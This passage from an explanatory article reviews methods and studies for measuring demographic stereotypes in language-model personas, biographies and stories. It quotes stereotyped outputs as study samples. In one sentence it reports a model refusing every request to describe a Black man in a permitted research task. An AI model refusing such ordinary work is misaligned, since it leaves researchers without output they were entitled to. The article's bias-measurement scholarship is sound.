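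All of these prompts used labels such as "a Black woman", and names can give different results. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) counted distinguishing words in self-descriptions by five models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Its prompts identified 15 groups either by label or by a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez". In every model, names produced fewer distinguishing words than labels. Presenting the person's details as interview questions and answers also lowered the count.

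One explanation is that names provoke less stereotyping. Another is that the models sometimes didn't connect a name with the intended group. For example, given a surname that Lutz and colleagues had chosen to suggest a Black American, one model wrote about a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" from Paris. When this happens, a model's score will improve even if it stereotypes the intended group just as much.

The count also lumps together different kinds of differences. When prompted to think of a Hispanic person, the larger OLMo 2 model wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English, so the distinguishing words for Hispanic men include "la", "mi" and "que". Answering an English prompt in Spanish is itself a stereotype, but a word count turns this single behavior into many distinguishing words.

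### Guessing the group from the description

In another method, the tester trains a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into groups, on most of the descriptions and then uses it to predict the group for each of the rest. If the predictions are more accurate than chance, the language model describes the groups differently.

Cheng and colleagues used a support vector machine, which gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a description. They first removed pronouns and explicit references to gender, race and ethnicity, because otherwise the classifier could rely on words such as "Asian". They trained the classifier on 80% of the descriptions and tested it on the other 20%.

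In a test with names, the tester also has to delete the names from the text and put all descriptions of the same name in either the training data or the test data. If Kazuyo's profiles were in both, the classifier could learn that a fondness for bonsai indicates Kazuyo and recognize her profiles in the test data without learning anything about Japanese names in general.

A classifier's accuracy means little without a baseline. With 15 groups of equal size, random guesses are right 6.7% of the time. But a classifier that only decides whether a description belongs to one particular group can be right 93.3% of the time by always answering "no". Cheng and colleagues trained yes-or-no classifiers like this, so the 96% accuracy they report for GPT-4 may be less impressive than it sounds.

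High accuracy shows that the descriptions differ, but not that the differences are harmful. Recognizing Japanese characters by their black hair counts as much toward accuracy as recognizing them by their shyness. Accuracy can also be low when the differences are harmful. Suppose a model describes two groups identically, except that it makes 5% of the characters in one group criminals. Even the best possible classifier would be right only 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, because the other descriptions don't differ between the groups.

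Monroe and colleagues have a more basic objection to using classifiers to find distinctive words. A classifier predicts a description's group from its words, but the tester already knows the group and wants to know how it affects the words. A classifier may also ignore a distinctive word if another word gives it the same information. Classifiers are therefore better for checking whether descriptions differ between groups, while word lists are better for identifying the differences.

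Neither method measures variety within a group. If a model describes every Kazuyo as a shy librarian, the sameness is part of the problem. Lutz and colleagues measured variety by converting each description into an embedding and averaging the distances between all pairs in a group. A low average means the descriptions resemble each other. Descriptions of men were among the most varied, and those of nonbinary people were the least. But the average doesn't show what the descriptions have in common, and raising the model's temperature usually increases the average without changing what the model has learned.

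### Associations between fields

When profiles have fixed fields, testers can measure how strongly two of them go together with a statistic called Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a model invents 100 men and 100 women and makes each of them an engineer or a designer. If gender made no difference, each gender would have the same number of engineers. The table shows these expected numbers in brackets:

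| | Engineers | Designers |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 (45) | 40 (55) |
| Women | 30 (45) | 70 (55) |

The calculation first adds up the gaps between the actual and expected numbers in a quantity called chi-squared, and then adjusts for the number of profiles n and the size of the table:

χ² = sum of (actual − expected)² ÷ expected

V = √[χ² ÷ (n × m)]

Here m is one less than the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. Each observed count in the table differs from its expected count by 15, so χ² = 225/45 + 225/45 + 225/55 + 225/55 = 18.2. With 200 profiles and m = 1, V is √(18.2/200), or about 0.30.

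By the usual conventions, a V of 0.30 is a medium association in a table of this size, but a large one in a table whose smaller dimension is four. Cao and colleagues therefore divide each V by the threshold for its table size before comparing models.

V has a serious problem with sparse categories. Even if gender and occupation are unrelated, the numbers in a table never match the expected ones exactly, and each additional category adds another chance mismatch. When there is no real association, V comes out at roughly

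√[(number of categories in the larger field − 1) ÷ n]

For 200 profiles with two occupations, this is √(1/200), or 0.07. With 51 occupations, it is √(50/200), or 0.5, which looks like a strong association but is only noise. If every character has a different job, each job belongs to only one gender, so V is exactly 1.

Models can easily produce this many categories. GPT-5 used 1,384 different occupations in the 10,000 profiles that Cao and colleagues collected from it. The researchers used GPT-5 to merge the occupations from all their models into 18 groups, checked the result by hand, and analyzed only the 50 most frequent names. With these smaller sets, chance has almost no effect on the scores for gender and occupation. It may still matter for names, since 50 names unrelated to the other attribute would produce a V of about 0.22 in 1,000 profiles and 0.07 in 10,000. When Cao and colleagues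 varied the sample from 5,000 to 20,000 profiles, the score for names and occupations was the least consistent of the 16 they tracked, which fits with chance contributing to it. Testers can check for this by shuffling the names among the profiles and recalculating V, because any association that remains is due to chance.

Merging categories can also hide gender differences between occupations. If nurses and doctors both count as "healthcare", a model could make every nurse a woman and every doctor a man without changing V. GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o on Cao and colleagues' score for gender and occupation, even though a smaller share of its nurses were women (86%, compared with 98% for GPT-4o).

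V also doesn't show the direction of a difference, so a model that made most women engineers and most men designers could get the same score as one that did the opposite. Because V only measures differences between groups, it is zero for a model that makes every character a librarian.

### Comparing characters with a population

The methods described so far compare groups of characters with each other. Testers can also compare the groups with population statistics. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases* does this with a binomial test, which calculates how likely the result would be if the model drew its characters at random from the real population.

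When GPT-4o mini received names that the study classed as Black, it described 23 of the 50 characters (46%) as Muslim. The reference figure is about 2%, so a random draw of 50 people would include one Muslim on average, and the probability of 23 or more is far below one in a billion.

A probability this small shows that the difference is not due to chance, but it does not measure its size. For that, the study uses Cohen's h, which compares two proportions p₁ and p₂:

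h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

For 46% and 2%, h is 1.49 − 0.28 = 1.21. By convention, an h of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The formula gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 2% to 12% has an h of 0.42, while a rise from 45% to 55% has an h of 0.20. This makes sense because the first rise makes a small group six times as large, while the second makes a large group slightly larger.

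The same study shows why effect sizes are necessary. GPT-4o mini made 2% of the characters with male names Buddhist, and 2% of those with White names. The effect size was tiny in both cases (h = 0.08), but the result was statistically significant only for the male names, which had 500 descriptions, while the White names had 50. The study's overall "deviation" score is the share of such tests that are significant, so it partly measures how many descriptions the researchers collected.

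Choosing the reference population is harder, because people with distinctive names are not typical of their group. The 2% figure covers all Black Americans, but the study took its names from babies born in New York City from 2011 to 2016, and the families who chose those names may well include a larger share of Muslims. A fair comparison would use the religion of people with these names, but such statistics rarely exist. For other fields, such as job and income, it is unclear whether a model should match the population at all, since the real distribution reflects past discrimination.

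A model can also deviate from the population without treating any group differently. When the prompt contained only a name, GPT-4o mini described nearly everyone as liberal. The study's "stereotype" score, which compares the distributions of answers between groups and is zero if they are identical, was only 0.007 for politics. The deviation score was 0.889 out of a possible 1, because almost no real group is as liberal as these characters. A reader who saw only one of these scores would get the wrong idea about the model.

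### Warmth and competence

Testers can sort words by warmth (friendliness and morality) and competence (ability and assertiveness) instead of analyzing them one at a time. Most tests measure where a group falls on each scale, but Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) argue in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* that this overlooks how often a trait comes up.

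For example, Americans who rate nurses and doctors on numerical scales consider them similarly warm and competent. But when they list whatever characteristics come to mind, they mostly use words about warmth for nurses and words about competence for doctors.

Nicolas and Caliskan calculate two scores. Representativeness is the share of words that concern a trait, whether positively or negatively. Direction is the average score of those words, where positive ones such as "smart" count as 1 and negative ones such as "unintelligent" count as −1. For example, if a model lists 50 characteristics for a name, and 18 describe high competence and 2 describe low competence, representativeness is 20/50 = 0.4 and direction is (18 − 2)/20 = 0.8.

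The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo list 50 characteristics that most Americans would associate with each of a set of surnames, and scored the words with published dictionaries. These were the results for competence:

| Surnames | Direction | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Hispanic | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| White | 0.88 | 0.43 |

The direction scores for Hispanic and white surnames did not differ significantly, so a standard test would have found no bias. But the model mentioned competence significantly less often for Hispanic surnames. Nicolas and Caliskan suggest that other topics, such as foreignness, may have taken its place. A developer who replaced unflattering words with flattering ones would improve the direction score but could leave this difference unchanged.

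Direction is unreliable when a trait rarely comes up, because it then depends on a few words. Kazuyo's profile lists six traits, including "wise" and "indecision". If a dictionary counts the first as high competence and the second as low, her direction score for competence is zero, based on just two words. Dictionaries also ignore context, so they may count "not lazy" as "lazy". They work better on lists of single words, which Nicolas and Caliskan requested, than on ordinary prose.

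The prompt also matters. A model that lists what most Americans would think is reporting stereotypes, which is different from using them when it invents a character. As a check, Nicolas and Caliskan asked the model for the characteristics it "believed" described each group, and their conclusions held, but this prompt still required the model to generalize about a whole group. Their results are also incomplete, since they tested no Black surnames and GPT-3.5 Turbo returned only warnings when asked about Black people as a group.

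### Human readers and model judges

All of these scores reduce a description to words or categories, and someone still has to read the text to judge whether a difference is a stereotype. Lutz and colleagues warn against interpreting such scores in isolation. They read their lists of distinguishing words and identified patterns that *Marked Personas* had described, such as resilience for Black characters and religion for Middle Eastern ones. They then counted how many descriptions contained words from each pattern. This method combines human judgment with a count that others can check.

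Readers disagree about what counts as a stereotype, so at least two of them should judge the same descriptions independently. The percentage on which they agree is a poor measure, because they will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each mark 10 out of 100 descriptions as stereotyped and agree on 90 of the 100. If each had picked 10 at random, they would still be expected to agree on 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or only 0.44. It is low because the readers marked only five of the same descriptions as stereotyped, and each marked five that the other did not. Testers should then discuss the disagreements, write clearer instructions and try again with new descriptions.

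The scores also depend on who the readers are. People from the group described may notice things that others miss, and readers in Japan may find a stereotype of Japanese women merely odd. High agreement among similar readers shows only that those readers share a standard.

Human readers can also check whether a statistical score reflects differences that people notice. In a small preliminary study by Cao and colleagues, all participants could tell output that scored "high" on the researchers' bias measure from output that scored "very high".

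Reading 10,000 profiles takes a lot of work, so testers increasingly have another language model do it. That model may share the biases it is supposed to detect. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025), a study of how consistently models play assigned characters, cautions that model judges can be biased towards certain demographic groups, especially in subjective tasks. For example, a judge that also associates the name Kazuyo with shyness may not label a shy Kazuyo as a stereotype.

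Testers should therefore check a model judge's agreement with human readers in the same way, with a separate kappa for each group, because a good average can hide poor judgments about one of them. They should also run the judge several times, and it should be a different model from the one that wrote the descriptions. If the judge rates warmth or competence, testers can show it the same description under two names and check that the rating doesn't change. This check doesn't work for ratings of stereotyping, since a fondness for origami may be a stereotype in a character named Kazuyo but not in one named Emily.

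### When two scores disagree

An invented example shows how much the choice of score can matter. Two models each write profiles for 100 Japanese and 100 English women's names. Each profile has an occupation field and a 100-word description of personality that doesn't mention the job, so there are 10,000 words of description for each set of names. These are the results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
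| Engineers, Japanese names | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Engineers, English names | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Cramér's V for name group and job (the rest are designers) | 0 | 0.30 |
| Uses of "delicate", Japanese names | 40 | 10 |
| Uses of "delicate", English names | 4 | 8 |
| z-score for "delicate", without a prior | 4.4 | 0.5 |

Model B is more stereotyped when measured by Cramér's V, and model A when measured by the distinguishing word. The better choice depends on what the profiles are for. Model A is better for generating test data for recruitment software, because the jobs it assigns don't depend on the name. A novelist who wants help with characters' personalities but will choose their jobs would be better off with model B.

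## Profiles and biographies written from a name

Several people have tested what models write about a character when the prompt gives little more than a name. The tests range from experiments with thousands of descriptions to a blogger's 24 biographies.

### Four hundred names and a ban on stereotypes

Kazuyo's profile comes from the most controlled of these tests. Siddique and colleagues used ten first names for each of 40 groups (20 ethnicities, each divided into women and men). They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all since superseded, profile each of the 400 characters three times, so each model wrote 1,200 profiles. In the prompt, they requested three personality traits, three negative traits and three hobbies per character, plus a "special move" because the characters were supposedly for a game.

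The researchers trained a classifier on 70% of each model's profiles and had it guess the group for the other 30%, which comes to 360 profiles. It was right this often:

| Model | Gender alone | Ethnicity alone | Ethnicity and gender together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.9% | 38.6% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.9% | 36.1% | 26.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.9% | 32.2% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.3% | 30.6% | 18.3% |
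| Chance | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |

The classifier assigned 120 of GPT-4o's 360 profiles to the correct group out of 40, compared with about nine expected from guessing. So the name clearly affected the profiles, even though the prompt told the models to treat all names the same. It is less clear whether that instruction had any effect, because the experiment did not test a prompt without it.

The gender column is probably the least concerning, even though it looks the most alarming. When the researchers removed each field in turn and retrained the classifier, removing height reduced accuracy on gender the most, by 4.7 to 10 percentage points. Men are taller than women on average, so a model isn't stereotyping when it makes male characters taller on average. Height doesn't explain the whole result, though, since the classifier still identified the gender of 83.9% of GPT-4o's characters without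 it.

Here is what happened to the accuracy for ethnicity and gender together when the researchers removed some of the other fields (in percentage points):

| Field removed | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | −4.1 | −4.8 | −3.6 | −8.0 |
| Height | −0.2 | −2.0 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| Skin colour | +0.6 | −1.1 | −3.1 | −2.2 |
| Hobbies | +0.9 | −0.6 | +0.5 | −1.4 |
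| Occupation | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Personality traits | +1.4 | −1.7 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Negative traits | +2.0 | −1.7 | +2.2 | 0.0 |

Religion was the most informative field for three of the models and tied with height for Claude 3 Opus. But most of the accuracy remained without it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 33.3% to 25.3%, still ten times the chance level.

The religions were predictable. In Llama 3 70B's profiles, "Jewish" distinguished Israeli names, "Hindu" Indian names, "Buddhist" Thai names and "Shinto" Japanese names. Siddique and colleagues object that such profiles define people by a few fixed characteristics and may marginalize those whose religion doesn't match their name. That worry is fair if nearly every Thai character is Buddhist. But most people in Thailand are Buddhists, so the word would help the classifier even if the model matched the real proportion. The classifier's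 accuracy therefore can't show whether the model exaggerates. That would require comparing the share of Buddhists among the Thai characters with the share in Thailand.

### Does the experiment clear the models on personality?

Removing the personality traits never changed the classifier's accuracy by more than 1.7 points, and removing the negative traits never changed it by more than 2.2. In several cases the classifier did better without them. These results are too weak to show that the models give everyone much the same personality, whatever the name.

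The fields overlap, so the effect of removing one understates how much information it contains. If the word "shy" is removed from Kazuyo's profile, the classifier can still use origami, Shinto and a height of 5.2 feet. The researchers also removed the two personality fields separately, so the remaining one could supply some of the same information.

Personality is also hard for this kind of classifier to use. It treats every word as unrelated to every other, even "shy", "reserved" and "quiet". Only about 21 of each group's 30 profiles were used for training, and these contain just 63 negative traits. With so few examples, a personality field may add more noise than information, which would explain why accuracy sometimes rose without it. The largest rise, 2.2 points, was eight profiles out of 360. A better experiment would train the classifier on the two personality fields alone and test whether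 its accuracy exceeds 2.5%.

Some of the negative traits that best distinguished the groups in the models' profiles are recognizable stereotypes, a few of them nasty. GPT-4o's traits included "shy" for Japanese women, "stern" and "rigid" for German men, and "aloof" for Slavic men. Llama 3 70B's included "manipulative" for Japanese, Chinese and Baltic women and "selfish" for Israeli men. But GPT-4o's also included "disorganized" for Nordic women and "overcritical" for Thai women, which match no widely held stereotype and may be accidents of a small sample.

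These lists need careful reading because they are based on Jensen-Shannon divergence, which grows whenever a word's share differs between two sets of texts, in either direction. A word could therefore appear beside a group because the model rarely used it there. That may be why GPT-4o's list puts "black" hair beside German, Dutch, Nordic and Baltic men, and "blonde" beside Turkish, Arab and Greek men. Alternatively, the model may have obeyed the ban on stereotypes only in the physical fields.

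GPT-4o's distinguishing hobbies were origami for Japanese women, calligraphy for Chinese men and women, cycling for Dutch men and soccer for African men. The distinguishing jobs included chef for Thai women and Italian men, data scientist for Chinese men and professor for Indian men. The word "asexual" distinguished Japanese women in GPT-4o's profiles and Japanese men in Llama 3 70B's, and Claude 3 Opus also described Kazuyo as asexual. Because this trait appears in models from three companies, it is unlikely to be an accident of one model's training.

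### Profiles of the same name on both sides

The classifier may have benefited from training on profiles with the same names as those in the test data. The researchers balanced the training and test data by group but not by name, and each name had three profiles. In a random 70/30 split, the other two profiles for a test character are both in the test data about 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). So for roughly 91% of the test profiles, the classifier had trained on at least one profile of the same name.

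If a model repeats details across profiles of the same name, the classifier could have recognized Kazuyo's profiles by their mentions of bonsai without learning what sets Japanese women's profiles apart. Keeping all the profiles of a name on one side of the train/test split would prevent this. The percentages would probably drop somewhat, but they are unlikely to fall to 2.5%, because the religions and hobbies clearly vary by group.

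The prompt also asked for a list of characters each time, so earlier profiles could affect later ones. If a list contained several names from the same group, their profiles could be similar partly because they were written in the same list.

### Four models and the religion of "White" names

*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* asked models for a free description as well as fixed fields, and compared the results with US statistics. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Cohere's Command R+. It used 100 popular names for each gender, ten for each of four ethnic groups, and ten for each generation. Each model described every name five times. The researchers also ran the test with stated labels, such as "a Hispanic man", so the results for names and labels can be compared.

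The most striking results concern religion:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White names described as Jewish | 82% | 80% | 78% | 72% |
| Black names described as Muslim | 50% | 46% | 40% | 44% |
| Asian names described as Muslim | 18% | 30% | 30% | 28% |
| Asian names described as Buddhist | 28% | 20% | 46% | 20% |

The effect sizes in the study imply that its reference figure for Jewish people among white Americans was about 3%. The results for labels show that the models do not represent most white people as Jewish, as the study's findings would suggest if taken at face value. When the prompt specified a White man or woman, GPT-4o mini made all 50 characters Christian. It did the same for Black and Hispanic characters, and made 98% of the Asian ones Buddhist.

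The names are a better explanation. The study took them from an analysis of babies born in New York City, which scored each name with an "ethnic neutrality index":

index = 1 − (W² + H² + B² + A²)

The letters stand for the shares of babies with the name who were White, Hispanic, Black and Asian. A name given only to White babies scores 0, and one divided equally among the four groups scores 0.75. The researchers wanted names that signal one group, so they chose those with the lowest scores.

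In New York, such a rule will tend to select Orthodox Jewish names such as Moshe, which few parents outside Jewish communities give a son. Tablet's *Moshe Esther among NYCs Top Baby Names* reports that in 2013 Moshe was the fourth most popular name for white boys in the city and Esther the third for white girls. Chaya, Miriam and Chana were also near the top. By 2014 Esther had risen to second, behind Olivia, according to JTA's *New Babies, Old Names* (2016), which credits the growth of Brooklyn's Orthodox population. Biblical names that other groups also use often would not pass the test. Leah and Sarah are presumably examples, since The Forward's *How Popular Are Jewish Baby Names In New York City?* lists both among the ten most popular girls' names for the whole city in 2016.

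The paper doesn't list its ten White names, so this is an inference, but the percentages support it. Four models from four companies all gave figures between 72% and 82%, as we would expect if about eight of the ten names were recognizably Jewish. The figures for Black names would fit a list with four or five Muslim names out of ten, perhaps from West African families, and the figures for Asian names would fit a list with two or three Muslim names.

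If so, the main result mostly shows that the models recognized the names, just as a reader would assume that a character named Moshe was Jewish. The mistake is treating these ten names as representative of white Americans and then comparing the characters with white Americans as a whole.

Inferring a character's religion from a name is reasonable, but inferring the character's job from that religion relies on a stereotype. Llama 3.1 70B made 12 of its 50 characters with White names rabbis. Half of the names were women's, so if all the rabbis were men, nearly half of the men were rabbis. That share would be far too high even if every name on the list were Jewish, because very few Jewish men are rabbis. The model also made 20% of the characters with Asian names monks.

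### Politics and the effect of a label

Like GPT-4o mini, other models made nearly everyone liberal when given names. Even the most conservative large group, men's names in Command R+, was 70.6% liberal and 24.6% conservative. The study suggests that the people who rated responses during training may have passed their own politics on to the models.

The prompt could have contributed, since it listed "liberal" first among three options. But "heterosexual" also came first in its list, and the models rarely chose it, so a preference for the first option can't fully explain the results. Reversing the order in half of the prompts would have tested whether order mattered.

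Labels brought out stereotypes that names did not. Llama 3.1 70B made 2% of the characters conservative when given names typical of the Baby Boomer generation, and all of them when given the label "Baby Boomer". For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share rose from 26% to 90%. Command R+ made 14% of the characters with White names conservative, but 60% of those with the label "White" and none of those with the label "Black".

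The jobs that GPT-4o mini chose most often show the same contrast:

| Group | Most common job with names | Most common job with labels |
|---|---|---|
| White | Social worker (44%) | Software engineer (30%) |
| Black | Community organizer (26%) | Community organizer (64%) |
| Hispanic | Graphic designer (28%) | Community organizer (48%) |
| Asian | Social worker (26%) | Software engineer (92%) |

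Only 6% of the characters with Asian names were software engineers, compared with 92% of those labeled "Asian". The name lists may explain part of the gap, because a list with several Muslim names suggests different people from the ones a model associates with the word "Asian". But the gap is as large for Baby Boomers, where religion has little to do with it. A more likely reason is that a label gives the model no information about the character except their group, whereas a name carries many associations.

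Labels can also produce reverse stereotypes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every request to describe a Black man, and its 25 descriptions of Black women were of 20 neurosurgeons and five engineers. These proportions don't match statistics for Black women or any other group, and it looks like the model replaced a stereotype with a new formula while trying to avoid it.

### Orientation, class and tone

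The models described few people as heterosexual. GPT-4o mini did so for 7% of men's names and 10.6% of women's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described 88.8% of the men as gay and 68.8% of the women as bisexual. One explanation in the study is that online text mentions minority orientations more often. Heterosexuality is unmarked, in the sense used earlier, because writers seldom mention that a character is heterosexual. When a prompt forces a model to state an orientation, most of the stated orientations in its training text are therefore minority ones. The result thus depends heavily on the prompt, and an open request for a biography might produce a very different one.

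The findings on class are less clear. The study reports that several models made characters with Black names lower-class more often, citing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did so for 12% of Black names and 4% of White ones. Those percentages are six characters and two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o mini made 50% of the characters with Black names lower-class, but also 44% of those with White names. With the label "White", it made no characters lower-class. The Orthodox names could again be the reason, since Brooklyn's Orthodox community has made the city's Jewish population less wealthy overall, according to JTA.

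The prompt had no field for personality. The closest measure was a tone score, again from −1 to 1, and names hardly affected it. With names, GPT-4o mini's median scores for the four ethnic groups ranged from 0.12 to 0.15. With labels, they ranged from 0.08 for White characters to 0.14 for Black characters. Tone is a crude measure of personality, because "shy and gentle" and "bold and funny" could score the same while describing opposite people.

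### One output per name

Journalists' trials are usually much smaller. In 2025 the news site Decrypt tested five assistants on a nursing student called Laura, using five different surnames and taking one output each. Because her occupation stayed the same, it can't explain any differences in the rest of her biography. But a single output isn't enough to separate the effect of a surname from ordinary randomness.

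Suppose an assistant puts Laura in Houston 40% of the time, in Chicago 30% and in Phoenix 30%, whatever her surname. Two outputs will name different cities 66% of the time, and five outputs will all name the same city only about 1.5% of the time. A tester who tried five surnames once each would almost certainly see differences, and could easily invent an explanation for them.

The share of a town's residents who are Hispanic is also a poor guide to where Hispanic people live, so a high share can make a stereotyped choice of home town look statistically justified. Suppose a model places a character named Laura Garcia in a town of 50,000 people, 80% of them Hispanic, rather than in a city of two million that is 30% Hispanic. The town has 40,000 Hispanic residents and the city has 600,000, so a Hispanic character drawn at random from the two would come from the city 15 times out of 16.

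### Six software engineers

In *Your Name Is a Prompt*, the blogger kolo describes 24 biographies written by an unspecified version of Claude Sonnet. They were generated in two rounds of 12, each covering two men and two women from each of Asia, Europe and Africa. In the first round, the prompt asked for a personal web page with a biography and told the model to put it online. In the second, it asked only for a short biography and a list of interests. The prompts stated each character's gender as well as the name.

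In the first round, all six men, including Hiroshi Tanaka, Lars Eriksson and Kwame Asante, were software engineers or developers. The six women had other jobs, including digital artist, graphic designer, cultural anthropologist and writer.

Twelve biographies are few, but this split is hard to put down to luck. If gender made no difference, any six of the 12 characters would be equally likely to be the software engineers. The probability that all six would be men is

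6/12 × 5/11 × 4/10 × 3/9 × 2/8 × 1/7 = 1/924

An equally clean split in the other direction would have been just as notable, so a cautious reader might double the probability to 1 in 462. With either figure, the model was almost certainly responding to gender.

Because the prompts stated the gender, the result may have come from the word "male" rather than the names. The larger study's prompts gave only the name, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still made nearly all the men engineers but fewer than a quarter of the women. This makes the blogger's result believable for names too, at least for this family of models. GPT-4o mini's most common job was graphic designer for both men's and women's names, so the pattern doesn't extend to every model.

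In the second round, the men's jobs were in architecture, mechanical engineering and software, while three of the six women were graphic designers. kolo attributes the difference between the rounds to the word "deploy", which may have led the model to associate the prompt with people who build websites. That is plausible, but the names also changed. The two Asian men in the first round were Hiroshi Tanaka and Wei Chen, so Takeshi Yamamoto, an architect from Kyoto whom the post also describes, can only have appeared in the second. The post's remark that Takeshi is "always an architect or engineer" therefore rests on one biography.

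The names also determined where people lived, although the prompts never mentioned a country. Japanese names led to Kyoto and traditional crafts, Swedish names to Stockholm and saunas, and Italian names to Florence. Placing a Takeshi Yamamoto in Japan is reasonable, but only about 1% of Japan's population lives in Kyoto, so a model that regularly chooses it is reproducing an image of Japan that appeals to tourists.

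### What the biographies say about personality

In the post, four of the six female characters had an "infectious laugh", three gave thoughtful gifts and two remembered everyone's birthday. Three of the six male characters had a dry sense of humour, and others had "quiet confidence" or were "methodical". All four African characters volunteered or mentored people, and none of the four Asian characters did.

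These figures are much weaker evidence than the one for software engineers. If the phrases had nothing to do with gender, the four characters with an infectious laugh would all be women 1 time in 33, assuming that no man had one, which the post implies but doesn't state. The three with a dry sense of humour would all be men 1 time in 11. The blogger also chose the phrases after reading the biographies. A biography contains dozens of phrases, so a reader who looks for differences between six women and six men will probably find a few that arose by chance. The split in jobs is less open to this objection, because occupation is an obvious thing to compare and a 1 in 924 result is less likely to turn up by chance in such a search.

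The pattern is still plausible, since warm women and competent men are among the oldest gender stereotypes, but the larger tests provide little support for it. One had no personality field, and the other had two, but its evidence consists of word lists from 30 profiles per group, in which the most convincing entry is "shy" for Japanese women. The claims about infectious laughs, dry humour and African volunteers come only from the blog post. By contrast, names affected religion and occupation in both larger tests, and the blogger's results on jobs are consistent with this.

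All of these models are old or unidentified. Giskard's *StereoTales* examined more than 650,000 stories by 23 leading models and found harmful associations in every model's stories, so newer models still have the problem. But it did not test biographies written from a name.

Testing the claim about laughter properly would not take much work. Suppose a model gives an infectious laugh to 20% of women and 5% of men. A tester would need about 75 biographies of each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. The biographies should come from many different names, with no stated gender, and the tester should choose which phrases to count before reading any of them.

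## Stories written around a named or gendered character

A profile lists a character's traits, but a story also shows what the character does, including who makes decisions and who needs help. Passing remarks in a story can also show what the model treats as unusual. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from a story that Llama 3.1 70B wrote about an older adult's career. A profile of Margaret would list "eager" as a compliment, but the words "despite her age" add the assumption that older women usually aren't eager.

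Stories can differ in who appears, what role each character has and what temperament the model gives them, and these can vary independently. A model could include many Hispanic characters but only as patients, or call a character brave but have someone else solve her problem.

Testers can measure a character's role by recording who solves the main problem and who helps. Sojib and colleagues did this for 594 stories about an older adult, a younger adult or just "a person", on everyday topics such as online banking. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, coded each story without being told which model had written it or which age the prompt had specified. Younger characters helped the protagonist in about 55% of the stories about older adults, and characters of the same age did so in 8%. But older protagonists solved the main problem themselves in 46% of their stories, compared with 57% for younger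 ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Ninety-six South African stories

In *Insidious by Design*, the South African academics McKenna and Tshuma (2026) looked at roles and temperament in stories about named characters. Between September 2025 and February 2026, they gave two story openings to ChatGPT, Claude, xAI's Grok and Microsoft's Copilot. In one opening, the character "got out of bed and...". In the other, the character collects a matric certificate, the South African school-leaving qualification, and can't wait to tell the family. Using 12 names, two openings and four assistants, they collected 96 stories. They also asked 16 questions about economic development, which involved no characters.

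Five of the names were Black African: Nompilo Tshuma, Nomfundo Moyo, Mthokozisi Sithole, Thando Magadla and Melukuthula. Schalk, Jacobus and Hennie van Wyk suggested Afrikaner men, who are white and speak Afrikaans. Trevino Naidoo suggested an Indian South African man. Jo-Anne Mitchell, Sioux McKenna and Jean were English-sounding or ambiguous.

The characters with Black African names tended to live in or near townships, the areas to which apartheid confined Black residents. They were short of money, and their families had made sacrifices for them. ChatGPT's Mthokozisi makes his bed the way his grandmother taught him, carries a notebook of goals that "sometimes felt impossibly big", and whispers encouragement to himself in isiZulu. ChatGPT's Schalk plans to celebrate with his family tonight, call his teachers tomorrow, register in January and join the engineering society in February. Grok's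 Schalk has a full bursary to study mechanical engineering at Stellenbosch. McKenna and Tshuma conclude that the Black characters are defined by the obstacles they have to overcome, and the white characters by their futures.

They found a similar contrast between women and men. Grok's Nompilo has no career or plans. She wakes with a "familiar weight in her chest", and her story centers on a text message from a former lover. Grok wrote Jean as a woman who earns three distinctions, but the story moves straight on to her mother's embrace. ChatGPT's Jacobus, by contrast, imagines being an engineer in five years and running his own company in ten.

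In the stories, fathers of every ethnicity were quiet men who smelled of engine oil, while mothers cried, hugged people and said the important things. When the story was about a Black man, his father had often died or disappeared before it began. McKenna and Tshuma connect this with a long history of government reports that described Black families as broken.

One of the names, Sioux McKenna, belonged to a researcher, which allowed an unplanned comparison. When ChatGPT was given only her name, it placed the character in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park, with a recurring dream about a mysterious man. When McKenna was logged in to her own account, the character was a higher education researcher in Makhanda, the South African city where McKenna works, drinking rooibos tea and thinking about a seminar. ChatGPT had apparently used information about the account holder. The comparison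 rests on one story from each session, but it suggests that a name has the most influence when the model has no other information about the person.

### How much the 96 stories can show

The set has only one story for each combination of name, opening and assistant, so a single story is weak evidence about any one name, and patterns across many stories are better evidence. The set includes 40 stories with Black African names and 24 about Afrikaner men, which is enough to reveal a large difference if someone counts it.

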